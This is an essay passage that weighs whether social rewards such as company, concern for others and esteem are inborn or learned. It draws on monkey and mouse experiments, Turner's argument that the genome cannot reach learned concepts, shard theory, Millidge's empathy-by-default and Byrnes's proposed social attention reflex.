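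In another of Harlow's tests, monkeys in a dim box could press a lever to open a window and look out. Those raised without any artificial mother were more interested in seeing another monkey than in seeing a cloth or wire mother. They can't have learned this from clinging to a mother. But this is only modest evidence of an inborn interest in company, because a live monkey moves, unlike the artificial mothers, and people had fed these babies by hand.

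Harlow also kept four monkeys from touching either an artificial mother or another monkey for about eight months. When they were then given a cloth mother and a wire one, they were afraid at first, but within days they were spending eight to ten hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour on the wire one. Monkeys raised with the cloth mother spent nearly twice as long on her. The four monkeys also lost their attachment quickly after a separation, while monkeys raised with her from birth kept theirs for 18 months. The liking for soft contact seems to need very little learning, but a lasting bond with a particular mother depends on early experience.

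### A need for company in mice

Drive-reduction theorists did not count company among the inborn needs. Liu and colleagues, who found the two groups of hypothalamic cells that track isolation and reunion, make a good case that mice have an inborn need for it. They took adult female mice that lived with their sisters, isolated them for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer the mice had been alone, the more contact they sought, and an hour together made up for five days apart.

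When the researchers used light to activate the isolation cells in mice that already had company, the mice sought even more company. They also avoided the chamber where this happened, so the activity seems to be unpleasant. But mice preferred the chamber where the researchers activated the reunion cells, and dopamine rose in the accumbens when mice were reunited. Company therefore seems to give a mouse both relief from something bad and a positive reward, which earlier experiments comparing company with isolation couldn't establish.

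The need for company is distinct from hunger and stress, because neither food deprivation nor physical restraint activated the isolation cells. One pathway from these cells even suppressed eating.

But the mice needed touch to be satisfied. Liu and colleagues separated sisters with a perforated divider that let them hear and smell but not touch each other, and after three days the mice wanted contact about as much as if they had been completely alone. Inspired by Harlow, the researchers then had isolated mice run 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth. These mice sought less contact with each other afterwards, while a bare tunnel made no difference. Even with no other mouse in the tunnel, the cloth quietened more than 90% of the isolation cells and excited about 35% of the reunion cells.

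So the inborn reward may be for gentle touch, and a mouse may have to learn that other mice provide it. The mice were also adults that had grown up with others, which could have shaped how their cells responded. A better test would be to raise mice without contact and record the same cells the first time another mouse touches them.

Atzil's team could also claim this result as support for their theory by counting touch among the body's needs. I think the two sides come close here to disagreeing only about words. The mice are evidence against the theory if allostasis covers only food, temperature and sleep, because they have a further need that only contact satisfies. But if allostasis covers anything a caregiver provides that feels good, no experiment of this kind could count against the theory.

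The evidence in people is harder to interpret. Dulac (2025), in *Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs*, reports growing evidence that humans, like other animals, regulate social contact as a basic need. If people crave company after a day alone, as they crave food after a day without eating, that suggests company is a need. It doesn't show that the need is inborn, because adults have had decades to learn what company brings, and people also miss things they have learned to value, such as their phones.

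### A small inheritance

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) takes a position in between. She thinks humans inherit modest adjustments to abilities that other animals also have, which she calls "Small Ordinary". Humans learn and remember more than other animals, pay more attention to faces and voices, and are more sensitive to social rewards. She thinks the rest comes from general learning and from what other people teach us. She argues against the view, set out by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, that humans inherit special mental machinery ("Big Special") for detecting social rules, obeying them and punishing people who break them.

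She tests whether a trait is innate by asking if a child's surroundings contain enough information for the child to learn it. If not, the trait is probably inherited. She thinks norms fail this test because parents constantly reveal what they approve of, whether or not they mean to teach it.

Heyes gives the example of a Victorian child who has to stand up whenever an adult enters the room. At first he does it for the smiles and attention. The feeling of rising from his chair occurs with these rewards so often that it becomes rewarding itself when an adult comes in. He now enjoys standing up even though he expects nothing in return. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and Heyes thinks it can amount to intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake.

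This is an attractive account of how particular customs take hold, but it still relies on inborn social rewards. It starts with a child who finds smiles and attention rewarding, and with a species that has inherited a greater sensitivity to them. Heyes rejects inherited machinery for norms, but someone could accept everything she writes about norms and still think that a smile is a primary reward and that Ingrid was born with a drive to be liked.

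### Wouldn't we unlearn it?

Harlow objected to drive reduction on theoretical as well as experimental grounds. He argued that laboratory animals soon lose a learned liking when it stops leading to food or drink, but children keep loving their mothers long after their mothers stop feeding them.

In a similar but more general argument, Byrnes reasons that anything a person wants for its own sake must have repeatedly led to primary reward within about a second, and must still do so. Like Ingrid, people usually enjoy being admired without thinking about the long-term benefits, so he concludes that feeling admired must lead to primary reward straight away.

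The arithmetic shows why this is appealing. Suppose Ingrid has learned to value compliments at 0.9 because they led to good things, and then they stop doing so. With α at 0.1, each empty compliment reduces that value by a tenth, so it falls to about 0.31 after ten compliments and about 0.09 after twenty-two. Few people seem to lose interest in compliments this way.

The learning side's best answer is that company keeps bringing benefits. A mother who no longer feeds her child still comforts him. The presence of someone we are attached to dampens the body's response to stress, an effect called social buffering, and *Rodent models of early adversity* describes it as a feature of attachment throughout life. Friends also cook for us, lend us money and look after us when we are ill. These benefits don't have to come every time for the learned value to last. If one compliment in five leads to a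 benefit worth 1, the value of a compliment settles at around 0.2 and stays there.

That answer works well for company, but less well for admiration from people who can do nothing for us. People who think social rewards are learned can reply that Ingrid doesn't distinguish sharply between admirers who can help her and those who can't, so the helpful ones keep all admiration rewarding. But people are good at learning such distinctions when money is involved, and it would be odd if they never learned this one.

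Another answer is that learned values may last longer than the simple rule implies. In some of his later tests, Harlow put the cloth mother inside a clear plastic box, so the monkeys could see her but not touch her. They were upset at first, then adapted quickly and explored the room from beside the box. They were still much calmer than when she was absent, even though she no longer provided the contact that presumably made her valuable. Harlow ran only a few of these tests, so they can't show that the value would have lasted indefinitely. The experiments on mice and sugar also suggest that an animal can stop acting on an association without losing it.

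Heyes's Victorian child is a harder case for both sides. If conditioned reinforcement can sustain itself after the smiles stop, Byrnes is wrong that a want needs a continuing supply of primary reward. If it can't, the child still stands up because adults still approve, and his motivation is less intrinsic than it looks. Testing this would require withdrawing the approval and seeing how long he kept standing up, since he would stand up every day under either explanation while the approval continued.

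Byrnes weakened his argument further when he agreed, in reply to a reader's question, that primary reward can include inherited reactions, such as disgust or arousal, that a learned prediction sets off. Suppose that years of comfort have taught Ingrid's body to relax when a friend walks in, and that relaxing is rewarding. The reward then follows immediately, as Byrnes requires, but she has learned what triggers it. His argument therefore gives us reason to look for a reward that is still being produced today, but it doesn't show that the trigger was social from birth.

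### Why do some people care about status more than others?

Byrnes also argues from differences between people. If seeking status were just a useful habit that everyone could learn, he asks, why would some people learn it so much more thoroughly than others in the same culture? He thinks it more likely that an inherited circuit estimates how much status a thought implies and multiplies the estimate by a factor F, which varies from person to person. If F is 0.1 for one translator and 0.8 for another, the same compliment will be eight times as rewarding to the second. He compares this to differences in hunger. Some breeds of dog are famously keener on food than others, and his own children hardly seem to want food when they are hungry and just get crankier.

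Byrnes treats differences between cultures, by contrast, as a sign of learning. A reader objected that he was using both the universality of status-seeking and its variability as evidence for genes. Byrnes replied that the drive exists in every culture and varies in strength within each one. That is consistent, but variation within a culture is only weak support for genes, because people in the same culture have different experiences. One child gets attention by performing, while her brother gets laughed at. Seeking admiration works better for good-looking or quick-witted people, so they may learn to do more of it.

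Showing that status-seeking is heritable wouldn't settle the matter either. Genes affect looks and wit, and may affect how fast people learn or how strongly they respond to all kinds of rewards. The same reader, who reports feeling no emotions about status, suspected that he and his children respond less to many things. To support a separate F for status, researchers would have to find people who differ in how much they enjoy admiration but respond alike to food, money and company, and whose histories don't explain the difference.

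The evidence from mice is better controlled, though it concerns company rather than status. Liu and colleagues compared six strains and found that all of them sought more contact after isolation, some weakly and one very strongly. The differences didn't follow the strains' known sensitivity to stress. In the strain that reacted most strongly, the isolation cells were also more active than in a strain that reacted moderately. We would expect this pattern if the strains had inherited different social drives. But the fostered rats are a reason for caution, because mouse mothers of different strains may also raise their pups differently. Swapping newborn pups between strains would help separate the effects of inheritance and upbringing.

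### Company, welfare and esteem

"Social reward" covers several things, though people often ask whether it is inborn as if it were one. Ingrid may enjoy Paul's company, want him to be happy and want him to admire her work, and any one of these could be an inborn reward while the others are learned.

The case for an inborn social reward is strongest for company. Infant monkeys prefer soft contact to the source of their milk, and mice have cells in the hypothalamus that respond to being alone and to gentle touch. I would bet that humans are also born liking touch, but it is less clear that we are born liking company without touch.

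None of this evidence addresses why people care about each other's welfare. A lonely mouse seeks contact, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it cares whether the other mouse is well or ill. People may learn to care because other people's distress has often coincided with their own, or a separate circuit may make another person's happiness rewarding.

Esteem is the hardest of the three for both sides to explain. Paul can admire Ingrid's chapter from another country without touching or communicating with her, so a circuit that responds to touch can't explain the reward. The learning side has to explain why his admiration feels so good to Ingrid when it has brought her nothing. If the reward is inborn, its proponents have to solve the symbol grounding problem by explaining how an inherited circuit can respond to something she understands only through learned concepts.

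## How can inherited circuits reward a thought that has to be learned?

A baby's cry reaches every hearing person's brain along the same nerves, so an inherited circuit at the end of those nerves could respond to it. But the news that Paul admires a chapter has no fixed sound or image. Ingrid might read it in an email, hear it from a friend in either of her working languages, or infer it from his sending the chapter to his own publisher. These events affect her in the same way only through concepts she has learned, so an inherited circuit that responds to all of them has to solve the symbol grounding problem.

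In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. Some pattern of firing in his cortex represents this insult and has to set off an inherited reaction. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, his example is Jun telling him that Xiu thinks he is cute. On his account, the cortex stores its learned concepts as entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184", and nothing about pattern 387294 marks it as being about Xiu.

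Let z be the activity in Ingrid's cortex at some moment. Her inherited circuits have to compute a reward r = f(z) that is high when z means "Paul admires my work" and low when z means "Paul admires the bus timetable". Her genes specified f before she was born, but what each z means depends on how her cortex happened to develop, and the same thought would be a different z in her sister's brain. A rule that relies on particular cells will therefore fail.

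A learning algorithm can discover which patterns go with being admired only if it receives a signal when she is admired and not at other times. Byrnes calls this a "ground truth" signal. Computing it is the original problem, so appealing to learning doesn't solve it. Learning about food is easier because taste and the state of the body supply the signal.

### What the genome can't find

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner concluded more broadly that the genome can't specify in advance how to read learned concepts in the cortex. Engineers who want an AI to value trees would face the same problem. The AI will learn some concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows where in the network that concept will end up or how the network will encode it. So nobody can write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the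 AI believes there are.

He infers that genes can't directly specify a circuit that detects whether a person is thinking about their family, considering cheating on a partner, or judging that someone else has higher status. Genes can specify circuits that respond to the senses, because the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places. He has no objection to an inherited detector for cute faces.

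A commenter on *The heritability of human values* (2022), an essay on genes and values, points out that humans have about 25,000 genes and about 100 trillion connections between brain cells, or 4 billion connections per gene. The commenter guesses that describing our inherited reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Genes clearly can't list adult desires one by one, but a few links to abstract concepts would take up little room, if there were a way to specify those links.

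If concepts develop in roughly the same place in everybody's brain, an inherited circuit could check that place. Turner objects that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit that checked where sighted people have the concept of a person would check the wrong place in a blind person. Since blindness doesn't stop people caring about each other, either no such circuit exists or it isn't an important cause of caring.

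This reply only rules out a fixed location. An inherited circuit could pick out a concept by example, by connecting itself to whichever cells respond to a few crude samples. In Byrnes's sketch of how goslings become attached to their mothers, an inherited detector for vaguely mother-like objects trains a learned predictor to recognise whatever is in front of the gosling between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The training then stops permanently, and the gosling follows that object, even if it's a boot or a box. Byrnes offers this as a plausible illustration and hasn't checked it closely against the research. For admiration, the samples might be a warm voice and steady eye contact, but the circuit would still have to generalise from those to an admiring email.

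A reviewer of Turner's essay raised a different objection. Evolution produced circuits for controlling the body long before it produced the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body. The concepts it learns may therefore be tied to the old circuits from the start. For example, just thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers bodily fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this connection gives the genome access to abstract concepts. The example shows that a learned thought can set off an inherited reaction. But people can learn to fear weapons because weapons cause pain, which the body detects, and the body has no comparable sensor for being admired.

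Turner first gave a 4% chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events, raised it to 8% after talking to a colleague, and then cut it to 3%, partly because of arguments from the 1950s against calling behaviour innate. This left him with the puzzle of why people "almost always care about other people" if no inherited circuit can detect and reward thoughts about them.

### Concepts that come ready-made

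Evolutionary psychologists who reject Byrnes's blank cortex would say the puzzle rests on a mistake, because some of the concepts are inherited too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, supporters of this view, known as massive modularity, usually hold that each specialised module contains innate concepts and knowledge about its own subject. The best-known example is a proposed module for detecting cheats.

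Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that motives and concepts evolved together. An inherited desire for esteem needs some inherited way of recognising esteem, so they conclude that people who inherit such desires must also inherit some concepts. Turner reasons in the opposite direction, from the claim that people learn the concept of esteem to the conclusion that genes can't directly supply the desire for it.

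The word "module" makes this disagreement look larger than it is. Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby, in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, point out that the term came from artificial intelligence, where it meant any mechanism organised to perform a particular function. By that definition, the hunger cells in the hypothalamus are a module, and Byrnes thinks there are many more like them. The disagreement is about whether the cortex contains inherited concepts.

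Byrnes also objects that something can be useful to an animal yet impossible to build. In the comments under *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), he imagines asking a programmer to edit the code that trains an image classifier. The classifier starts from random settings and learns from pictures the programmer doesn't control. The edit should leave the trained classifier confused about the shape of Toyota Camry tyres and nothing else. He says no edit could do this. The comparison explains his position well, but it assumes that the cortex starts out as blank as the classifier, which the other side denies.

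A more modest version of the modular view might work better. Ingrid could inherit only a rough template, something like "that person thinks well of me", and learn who counts and what they might admire. The genome would then have to encode much less than a full set of social concepts. But a smaller grounding problem would remain, because she would still have to learn that a remark about her handling of the subjunctive fits the template, and she would need a signal to correct her mistakes.

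### Values grown from simple rewards

Turner's own answer, shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope, relies on simple rewards and a great deal of learning instead of inherited concepts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward circuits, and credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Repetition produces a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. Ingrid might have one that is active when she revises a chapter and inactive when she does her taxes. The theory holds that human values are collections of shards.

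The eyes can detect a smile, so this explanation avoids Turner's inaccessibility problem. It also fits the way people's concerns change with their surroundings. But it starts from a reward for a friend's smile, and the source of that reward needs explaining too. An enemy's smile makes much the same image on the retina, so a simple inherited rule that rewarded smiles would reward both. If Ingrid prefers her friend's smile because her friends have brought her good things, then the smile's value comes from those other rewards, as Atzil's team would say. The theory then faces the same doubts about unlearning as theirs.

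People usually aren't content when a friend smiles while miserable, though a learner that simply wanted smiles should be. In a comment on Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Byrnes gives the example of Alice, who has stolen his kettle. He would be pleased to learn that she had burned her fingers on it, even if she was alone and never saw another person again. His pleasure would depend on her feelings, not her visible behaviour. Another reader reported that he could react to the thought of Alice smiling, but not to the bare idea that she was happy. If he is typical, simple rewards for visible behaviour could explain more of our social life than Byrnes thinks.

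ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, also criticises the theory, arguing that it neglects top-down influences, which may make learned values less tied to particular contexts. For example, a single remark that Paul praises everybody could spoil his compliments for Ingrid in every setting. *The heritability of human values* criticises the theory using behaviour genetics, the study of how far genes explain differences between people. Heritable differences in values are less of a problem for the theory than they may appear, because genes could affect how rewarding a person finds a smile without encoding the value the person learns from it.

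### Empathy by default

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks caring about others can start without a social reward. He argues in his essay that empathy arises naturally in any brain that learns to predict its own rewards.

Millidge argues that the brain receives only a few kinds of reward signal, but the cortex can represent a vast number of situations, most of which the animal has never been in. To plan, the brain has to estimate how good or bad each of these would be. So it trains a predictor, which Millidge calls a learned reward model, on the situations it has experienced, and uses it to estimate the rest. This predictor does roughly the same job as the learned value V.

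Such a predictor gives similar outputs for similar patterns of brain activity. "I burn my hand" and "Paul burns his hand" both involve burning, a hand and pain, so their patterns should overlap. A predictor that has learned from Ingrid's own burns will then rate Paul's burn as bad too, even though her primary rewards are entirely selfish. Millidge calls this misgeneralisation. The brain could avoid it by keeping two versions of every concept, one for oneself and one for others, but that would take at least twice as much storage and twice as much data to learn. He thinks the same saving in storage and data explains "mirror neurons", cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do it.

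Millidge separates three abilities that people often call empathy. Working out what others are thinking comes from learning to predict the world, and someone can be very good at it without caring about them. The desire to help comes from the misgeneralising reward predictor. Wincing at another person's injury comes from separate predictors of bodily reactions such as flinching, mainly in the amygdala.

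The theory implies that people should empathise more with those who resemble them, and that nearly all mammals should show some empathy. Millidge thinks the evidence supports both predictions. But the evidence is also consistent with rival theories, because an evolved circuit for helping relatives and allies would also make people favour those who are similar to them.

He also cites a brain-imaging study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, who first responded to the pain of both groups and then suppressed their response to the other group's pain. He takes this to mean that empathy is automatic and that people learn to inhibit it. But if a brain can learn to respond differently to two strangers' pain, it should learn even more easily to distinguish a stranger's pain from its own.

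### Tofu and feta

Byrnes finds the argument "really obviously flawed". Tofu and feta are both food, look alike and are eaten with a fork, so their patterns in the brain should overlap too. But no sensible adult likes feta because they like tofu. Adults know the two taste different and form separate opinions of them.

Byrnes then compares eating tofu himself with his friend Ahmed eating it. He tastes, chews and feels full afterwards only when he is the one eating. His world model has to distinguish the two situations to predict what will happen in each, and the reward predictor can use the same distinctions. A reward always follows when he eats tofu and never when Ahmed does, so the predictor should soon learn to value only the first. Byrnes makes the same argument about his own happiness and Ahmed's.

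A reader objected that imagining something pleasant with tofu can make the same thing seem pleasant with feta. Byrnes agreed that if he enjoys the feeling of a fork sliding into tofu, he has good reason to expect to enjoy it with feta, but said the similarity is irrelevant if he picks up tofu only because he likes the taste. He thinks brains are good at tracking whether the reason something felt good applies to the new case. Being punched is bad because it hurts, and Ahmed being punched doesn't hurt Byrnes. So when Ahmed is punched, a person without any social instincts might briefly think of his own stomach, notice that it is in no danger and carry on.

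Even where value carries over, it may not turn into concern. One of Millidge's readers pointed out that if you see that someone likes chocolate, the natural lesson is that chocolate would be good for you to eat, not that it's good when they eat it. If there is only one bar, that lesson leads to a fight over it. Another reader, commenting on Byrnes's essay, described turning a strategy game around at the last minute and chuckling at the opponent's imagined dismay. Understanding that dismay more accurately wouldn't make the player share it.

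Byrnes accepts part of Millidge's story. A baby who likes hugs may feel good about seeing someone else get one, until experience corrects the mistake. Byrnes also accepts that the overlap between the concepts is permanent, since an adult who thinks of Ahmed eating tofu still uses many of the cells that represent tofu. Byrnes denies only that this overlap can sustain a motive by itself.

### How long would the mistake last?

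Suppose a predictor in Ingrid's brain has learned to expect pain, on a scale where a burn of her own counts as 1. When she sees Paul burn his hand, it predicts 0.6. No pain follows, so the error is −0.6. If the learning rate is 0.2, each such event removes a fifth of the remaining prediction, and after n events it has fallen to

0.6 × 0.8ⁿ

After ten events it is about 0.06. If her concern for Paul depended on this number, she could lose most of it after a year of his careless cooking.

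The overlap might save Millidge's theory, because Ingrid also keeps burning herself, which partly restores her response to Paul's burns. Suppose three groups of cells feed the predictor: one active for any pain, one for her own pain only, and one for other people's pain only. They initially contribute 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which gives 1 for her own burns and 0.6 for Paul's. Each correction changes the contributions of the two active groups equally. Ten burns to Paul reduce the "any pain" contribution to about 0.33 and the "other people's pain" contribution to −0.27. The predictor now gives only 0.73 for Ingrid's own burns, which is too low. Ten burns of her own nearly correct this, and they also raise the "any pain" contribution to about 0.45. Her response to Paul's burns therefore recovers from 0.06 to 0.18.

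But the recovery is temporary. If both kinds of burn keep happening, the contributions approach 0.4, 0.6 and −0.4. Her own burns then produce a prediction of 1 and Paul's produce 0, so no errors remain to change the contributions.

If instead only the "any pain" cells feed the predictor, it can't distinguish Ingrid's burns from Paul's, and its prediction stays near the proportion of burns that are hers. If one burn in four is hers, it predicts about 0.25 for every burn. Ingrid would keep some concern for Paul but badly underestimate the danger to herself.

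So the dispute is about whether the predictor both receives information about whose pain it is and gets corrected when no pain follows. If both happen, empathy by default fades away. Byrnes doubts that the brain could keep that information from the predictor. In the comments under Millidge's essay, he suggests instead that the brain detects when a thought is about someone else's feelings and withholds the correction.

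Slow correction could also preserve a response for a long time. At a learning rate of 0.01, Ingrid's prediction would still be about 0.54 after ten of Paul's burns. Byrnes thinks this may partly explain why adults wince when they see someone punched in the stomach. Even if a sudden movement has only a 2% chance of ending in a blow, it's worth tensing your stomach every time, so the brain should learn very little from false alarms. He doesn't think slow correction can explain concern for others, because judging whether a thought is good or bad matters far more than deciding when to wince. By his rough estimate, the brain devotes about 10,000 times as many neurons to judging thoughts as to deciding when to wince. Millidge's theory therefore explains wincing more convincingly than the desire to help.

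A comment under *Neuroscience of human social instincts* points out that a learner can get rid of its discomfort at another person's pain in two ways. It can break the link between "she feels pain" and its own pain, or it can stop having the thought that she feels pain. One of Millidge's readers likes burgers and admits to not thinking about how they are made. Such avoidance is a problem for any theory in which another person's suffering is simply unpleasant, because avoiding the thought is often easier than helping.

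### Where Millidge and Byrnes come together

When Byrnes first raised the problem of unlearning, using chocolate as his example, Millidge accepted that the misgeneralisation might not last, since people do lose a lot of empathy with age and repeated exposure. He suggested that where they keep it, another brain mechanism supplies real reward or punishment when the empathetic prediction occurs. This mechanism might check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and produce shared happiness or schadenfreude accordingly. Byrnes was already looking for a mechanism like that. Both agree that the overlap is a starting point and that something else has to turn it into a lasting motive.

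A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* restated Millidge's claim in this weaker form, saying that a learned reward model creates the potential for empathy and that in some species the environment might then produce it. If young animals can rarely manage alone, the welfare of others predicts their own. Assigning value to others' welfare would then be accurate, so there would be no error for learning to correct.

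Byrnes answered that people notice when their circumstances change. As a child he was forbidden to drive, but when he was old enough he started driving without hesitation. If he had valued his parents' happiness only because he depended on them, he should have stopped when he began to support himself. He added that adolescents often show little interest in their parents' welfare while they still depend on them. The commenter replied that being nice to people keeps bringing benefits almost everywhere, the same argument the learning side makes about company.

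That could explain much of ordinary politeness. But Byrnes thinks someone who is kind only for the benefits will betray you as soon as they would gain from it. To explain why many people don't, the commenter's theory would have to say that they stay kind out of habit after kindness stops benefiting them. Byrnes thinks adults adapt too well for that, since they don't keep wearing winter coats in the tropics. This argument may be too hasty, because a coat in the tropics is uncomfortable at once, while people are rarely certain that they can be unkind without consequences. Still, it is hard to explain why parents give up sleep and money for a severely disabled child by saying that they have misjudged what they will get back.

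### What an answer has to add

Any successful theory needs a signal that carries information about another person's feelings and arrives at a place in the brain that the genome can specify in advance. The most promising source is the overlap between the thoughts "I am happy" and "Paul is happy", and Byrnes builds his theory on it. Some inherited circuit must then turn that signal into reward, with the opposite sign if the other person is an enemy, and experience must not train this response away.

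The link also has to survive changes in the people concerned and in the brain that represents them. A comment under *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* points out that parents go on loving a child who looks less like a baby every year. The parents' concepts also change as they learn, so a predictor that stopped learning would slowly become less accurate. But a predictor that keeps learning can be corrected in the way that removes empathy in the toy example. A gosling can manage with a predictor that stops learning on its first day, because its mother's appearance will stay much the same.

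## How might a brain turn another person's feelings into its own reward?

If a brain keeps correcting its predictions, it will learn that other people's pain doesn't hurt it, but if it stops, it will gradually misread people. Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids both problems by correcting certain predictions only at certain moments. He published the idea in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* in 2024 and rewrote its central sections in May 2026.

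The hypothesis has four parts: inherited detectors for other people, learned predictors that extend what those detectors can pick up, involuntary attention that controls when some of the predictors learn, and brief moments when the brain treats its own concepts of feelings as information about somebody else. An inherited circuit then turns that information into reward.

### Detectors and predictors

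Byrnes starts with fear of spiders because it is simpler than friendship. He proposes that the brainstem has an inherited detector for anything that looks and moves roughly like a big spider. When the detector fires, it triggers physiological arousal, a state of bodily alertness with a racing heart. Because it relies on simple patterns of shape and movement, it also fires at harmless centipedes and can miss an odd-looking venomous spider that keeps still.

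He thinks nearly all animals have similar detectors for members of their own species. In humans, these would respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. His evidence is that nearly all animals have inborn behaviours towards their own kind, such as mating, fighting, huddling and feeding their young. They couldn't direct these behaviours at the right targets without some inborn way of recognising those targets.

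The detectors for people trigger what Byrnes now calls the social attention reflex. In 2024 he called it a "thinking of a conspecific" flag, but "flag" suggests a signal that stays on as long as the thought lasts. The new name describes it as involuntary and brief, like a startle.

Detectors can't explain why you tense up when a friend tells you there is a spider behind you, so Byrnes adds the short-term predictor, a small learning device with two inputs and one output. The context input carries the cortex's current thoughts and perceptions. The supervisor input carries the inherited reaction that the device is learning to predict. Each time the spider detector triggers arousal, the predictor strengthens its links from the concepts active at that moment, such as the word "spider" or the look of a web. Later, the word alone produces an output, which can trigger arousal without the detector.

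Predictors extend the social attention reflex in the same way. Paul's face and voice have triggered it in Ingrid many times, so the thought of him can trigger it even when he is in another country.

### Why a mere thought can be rewarding

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes compares seeing a big spider with knowing that one is nearby but out of sight. Both situations are dangerous, but the genome can build a detector only for the visible spider.

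Suppose seeing a spider produces a reward of −1. Thinking about a hidden spider involves many of the same concepts, so the thought starts with a learned value of −0.6. If the similarity affects only this learned value, the person receives no punishment while the spider is hidden. The value then fades towards 0, as Ingrid's response to Paul's burns did, and the person learns that a spider is harmless when their eyes are closed.

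Byrnes calls this generalisation downstream of the reward signal, and he thinks the brain also generalises upstream of it. When it does, a short-term predictor responds to the thought of the hidden spider and sets off the brainstem's reaction, which produces a real punishment of, say, −0.6. The learned value and the reward now match, so there is no error and the value doesn't change. Similarly, hearing that Paul is well could give Ingrid a real reward without her seeing or hearing him.

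But a predictor that triggers the reaction it predicts will always seem to be right. Something has to stop it, or people would never get over a false alarm. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* sketches how a small child might get used to a stranger. At first, the child's predictors and detectors keep the fear going. Eventually, other brainstem circuits register that nothing bad has happened, a new toy makes playing appealing, and the child relaxes. The predictor then learns to expect relaxation. Upstream generalisation can therefore prolong a response, but inherited rules still determine how long the brainstem keeps acting on the prediction, so a lasting response to other people's feelings needs more protection than upstream generalisation provides.

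### Attention and the timing of learning

When a spider appears at the edge of your vision, your eyes, head and thoughts all turn towards it. Byrnes argues that the brainstem then forces the cortex to attend to what the eyes are seeing. At other times, a person can look at a swamp while picturing Taylor Swift's new dress, because some of the higher visual areas have stopped following the eyes.

The 2024 version used involuntary attention to explain how people learn to fear the right things. Suppose you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If the daydream continued, your predictor would link the fear to her. Involuntary attention replaces the daydream with thoughts about the spider, and the predictor learns only while you are attending to what you see. Byrnes removed this example in May 2026 because he had described it partly wrongly and it had little to do with social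 feelings. He still thinks the brain solves the problem in roughly this way.

The new example concerns interoception, the brain's sense of the state of the body, which for Byrnes includes pain, temperature and gentle touch. An itchy bite draws attention to the body, much as a spider draws attention to what the eyes see. While Ingrid is attending to her body, her feeling concepts have to fit what she senses there, so if her heart is racing, her concept of agitation will be active. A predictor that receives those concepts as context and her actual arousal as the training signal can learn which of the cortex's unlabelled patterns represents agitation.

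Byrnes calls this kind of predictor an "interoceptive concept finder". He compares it to the linear probes used in AI research, which are simple programs trained to find where a neural network represents a particular thing.

The concept finder has to stop learning when a person isn't paying attention to their own body. Suppose Ingrid is translating a scene in which a character flies into a rage. Her concept of rage is active, but her body is nearly calm. If the concept finder for anger kept learning, it would learn only a weak association between the concept of rage and actual rage. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem sets the concept finder's learning rate to zero at such times, though it still produces an output.

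This arrangement could have been useful before it had any social function. When Ingrid imagines giving up translation for an office job, a concept finder can send her brainstem a signal of how she would probably feel, which helps her plan.

Byrnes warns that we can't check any of this by introspection, because shifts of attention that last a fraction of a second are hard to notice. People see colour well only near the centre of their field of view, for example, but most think they see it across the whole field. The warning is reasonable, but it means readers can't test the least familiar part of the theory against their own experience.

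### Reading one's own feelings as someone else's

When Ingrid notices Paul, her social attention reflex draws her attention to him and, for a moment, away from her own body. Her feeling concepts no longer have to match her bodily sensations, so they come to match the rest of her thought, which is about Paul. If he is smiling, the feeling concept that becomes active will probably be pleasure.

She learned this connection by noticing that she was smiling when she felt pleased. Now, seeing Paul smile activates her concept of smiling, which weakly activates her concept of pleasure, and the concept finder for pleasure sends a weak signal to her brainstem. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. A gate passes the signal on to the social circuits only while the reflex is active, so the signal that gets through carries information about how Paul seems to feel.

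If this works, it solves the symbol grounding problem for other people's feelings. The inherited circuit only has to receive a signal, along a connection that the genome can specify in advance, at a moment when the signal is likely to be about someone else. It doesn't have to find the concept "Paul is pleased" in the cortex.

The 2024 version uses an example to explain why the brain needs at least two predictors for the same reaction. An employee finds it stressful to talk to his tyrannical boss, Zoe. One of his predictors takes what he sees as its context, and it predicts arousal whenever she approaches because her approach has so often led to his own stress. Another predictor, a concept finder, takes his feeling concepts as its context. Only the visual predictor signals stress when Zoe approaches in an excellent mood, but both do when she looks frantic. The brainstem can therefore distinguish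 a situation that is stressful for him from one in which Zoe is stressed. The 2026 version omits this example but keeps the two kinds of predictor.

The timing of learning also explains how Ingrid's response to Paul's burns could last. Her predictor lost its initial response of 0.6 because every burn that didn't hurt her counted as an error. On Byrnes's account, her attention leaves her own body when Paul burns himself, so the learning rate drops to zero and the 0.6 survives. When she burns her own hand, learning is switched on, so the predictor also keeps up with changes in her own feeling concepts. This account makes use of the lasting overlap between concepts that Byrnes accepted in *Against empathy-by-default*.

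However, learning would have to switch off almost completely while Ingrid was thinking about Paul's pain. Even at a learning rate of 0.01, her response would fall from 0.6 to about 0.22 after a hundred of his burns if nothing restored it. Byrnes doesn't say how much residual learning the circuit could tolerate.

The mechanism covers only feelings. If Ingrid works out that Paul is looking at a saxophone, her brainstem can't use the information, because it has no inherited response to saxophones. It does have inherited signals for arousal, body temperature and goosebumps. Byrnes therefore predicts that our inherited social reactions respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think.

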